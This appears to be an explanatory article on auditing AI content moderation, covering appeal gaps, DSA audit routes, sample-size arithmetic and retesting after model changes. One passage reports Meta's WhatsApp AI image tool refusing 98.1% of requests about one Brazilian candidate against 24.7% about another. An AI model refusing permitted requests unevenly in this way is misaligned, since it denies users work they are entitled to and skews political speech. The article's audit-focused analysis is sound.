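A wrongly banned user's options depend heavily on where they live. A user in Lisbon can insist that software alone doesn't decide the appeal, and can then take the case to an outside body. A user in London can complain to the platform, but may have to rely on data protection law to get a person involved. In most of the United States, users depend on what the company chooses to offer.

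### Mistakes that nobody contests

Even a fair appeals process corrects only the mistakes that people contest. Many users don't bother to appeal, don't know that they can, or are afraid of drawing more attention to their accounts. Others never learn of the decision because the platform reduced their post's reach without telling them.

This also makes appeal statistics a poor way to compare groups. Take an invented platform that is equally accurate in two languages. It restores 80% of the wrongly removed posts whose authors appeal, and none of the others:

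| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Permitted posts removed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals over violations | 450 | 450 |
| Appeals over permitted posts | 400 | 50 |
| Posts restored | 320 | 40 |
| Appeals that succeed | 38% | 8% |
| Permitted posts still down | 680 | 960 |

Speakers of language B seldom appeal when a company wrongly removes their posts, perhaps because the appeal form is in English. They end up with 280 more permitted posts still removed, yet if the company looked only at appeals, it would conclude that its model works much better in language B.

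Hateful posts that a model misses are even less visible. A person who reported a post can contest the decision to leave it up, at least in the EU. But nobody will report a coded insult that reaches only people who enjoy it.

### What an outside audit needs

An audit can find these mistakes because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. The auditor samples posts, has people who know the language and the rules judge them without seeing what the model decided, and compares their decisions with the model's.

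An auditor needs data that only the company has. In his order of 10 October, Bellizze wrote that the alleged restrictions had taken place in an environment that only Meta controls. Published totals and general assurances aren't enough, as the Brazilian court found. An auditor needs the individual records, including the text of the post, the model's version and score, the rule it applied, any human decision and the result of any appeal. Some of this is private, so auditors may have to work on the company's premises or in a secure system.

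The EU's Digital Services Act provides two routes to platforms' internal data. Article 37 requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to all relevant data. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study the risks a platform creates. Having both routes is useful because auditors paid by the company may hesitate to upset a client, while researchers are more independent but usually have less time and money.

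The results need to be broken down by group and language. In the TSE case, an example from outside moderation, Lula's campaign complained that an AI image tool on WhatsApp refused requests about him while accepting similar ones about Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta's data showed that, before corrections, its AI tool had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of those about the other. Meta blamed a gap in its filters. A combined refusal rate would have hidden the difference. Outsiders could have tested some requests but could not have counted them all.

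Language breakdowns are affordable. The number of posts an auditor has to sample is roughly:

> n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here *p* is the expected error rate and *e* is the acceptable margin of error at 95% confidence. If about 5% of removals are mistakes and the auditor wants to estimate that rate to within one percentage point, *n* is about 1,825. Doing this for all 24 official EU languages would take 43,800 posts. At two minutes each, that is 1,460 hours, less than a year's work for one person. The work would have to be divided among speakers of every language, but a large platform could easily pay for it, even with three people judging each post.

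A sample of removed posts measures only precision. To find missed hate, the auditor has to sample posts that stayed up, and hate is rare among them. If 0.29% of posts are hateful, as researchers found on Twitter in 2022, a random sample of 1,825 would contain about five hateful posts. An auditor who wanted 200 would have to read about 69,000 posts. The auditor can read fewer by sampling heavily from posts that users reported or that the model scored as doubtful, and lightly from the rest, then weighting the results to match the whole platform. The light sample is still necessary because only it is likely to include coded hate that neither the model nor users noticed.

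Mistakes are harder to break down by the author's group, since a platform shouldn't keep a list of its gay or Black users. Auditors can instead recruit volunteers who tell them which groups they belong to and share their removal notices. The volunteers won't be typical of all users, but the auditor can compare how often each group's removals were mistaken without the platform learning anyone's group.

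An annual audit can also be out of date within weeks. An audit of Gemini, for example, would have been little use for judging Meta's moderation after its reported switch to Muse Spark. A company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the threshold. It can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of labelled posts, with enough examples of quoted hate, reclaimed slurs and each language. The auditor should report how many verdicts changed as well as the overall score, because new mistakes can cancel out corrections in the score. The posts must stay secret, or developers may train the next model on them.

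An audit might find that a model removed three times as many permitted posts in one dialect as in another, but the affected users would still have to appeal to get their posts back. A company can search its past removals for the same kind of mistake, have people review them, and restore the wrongly removed posts without waiting for complaints. Regulators could require this whenever an audit finds a serious fault, which would also help users who don't know they can appeal.
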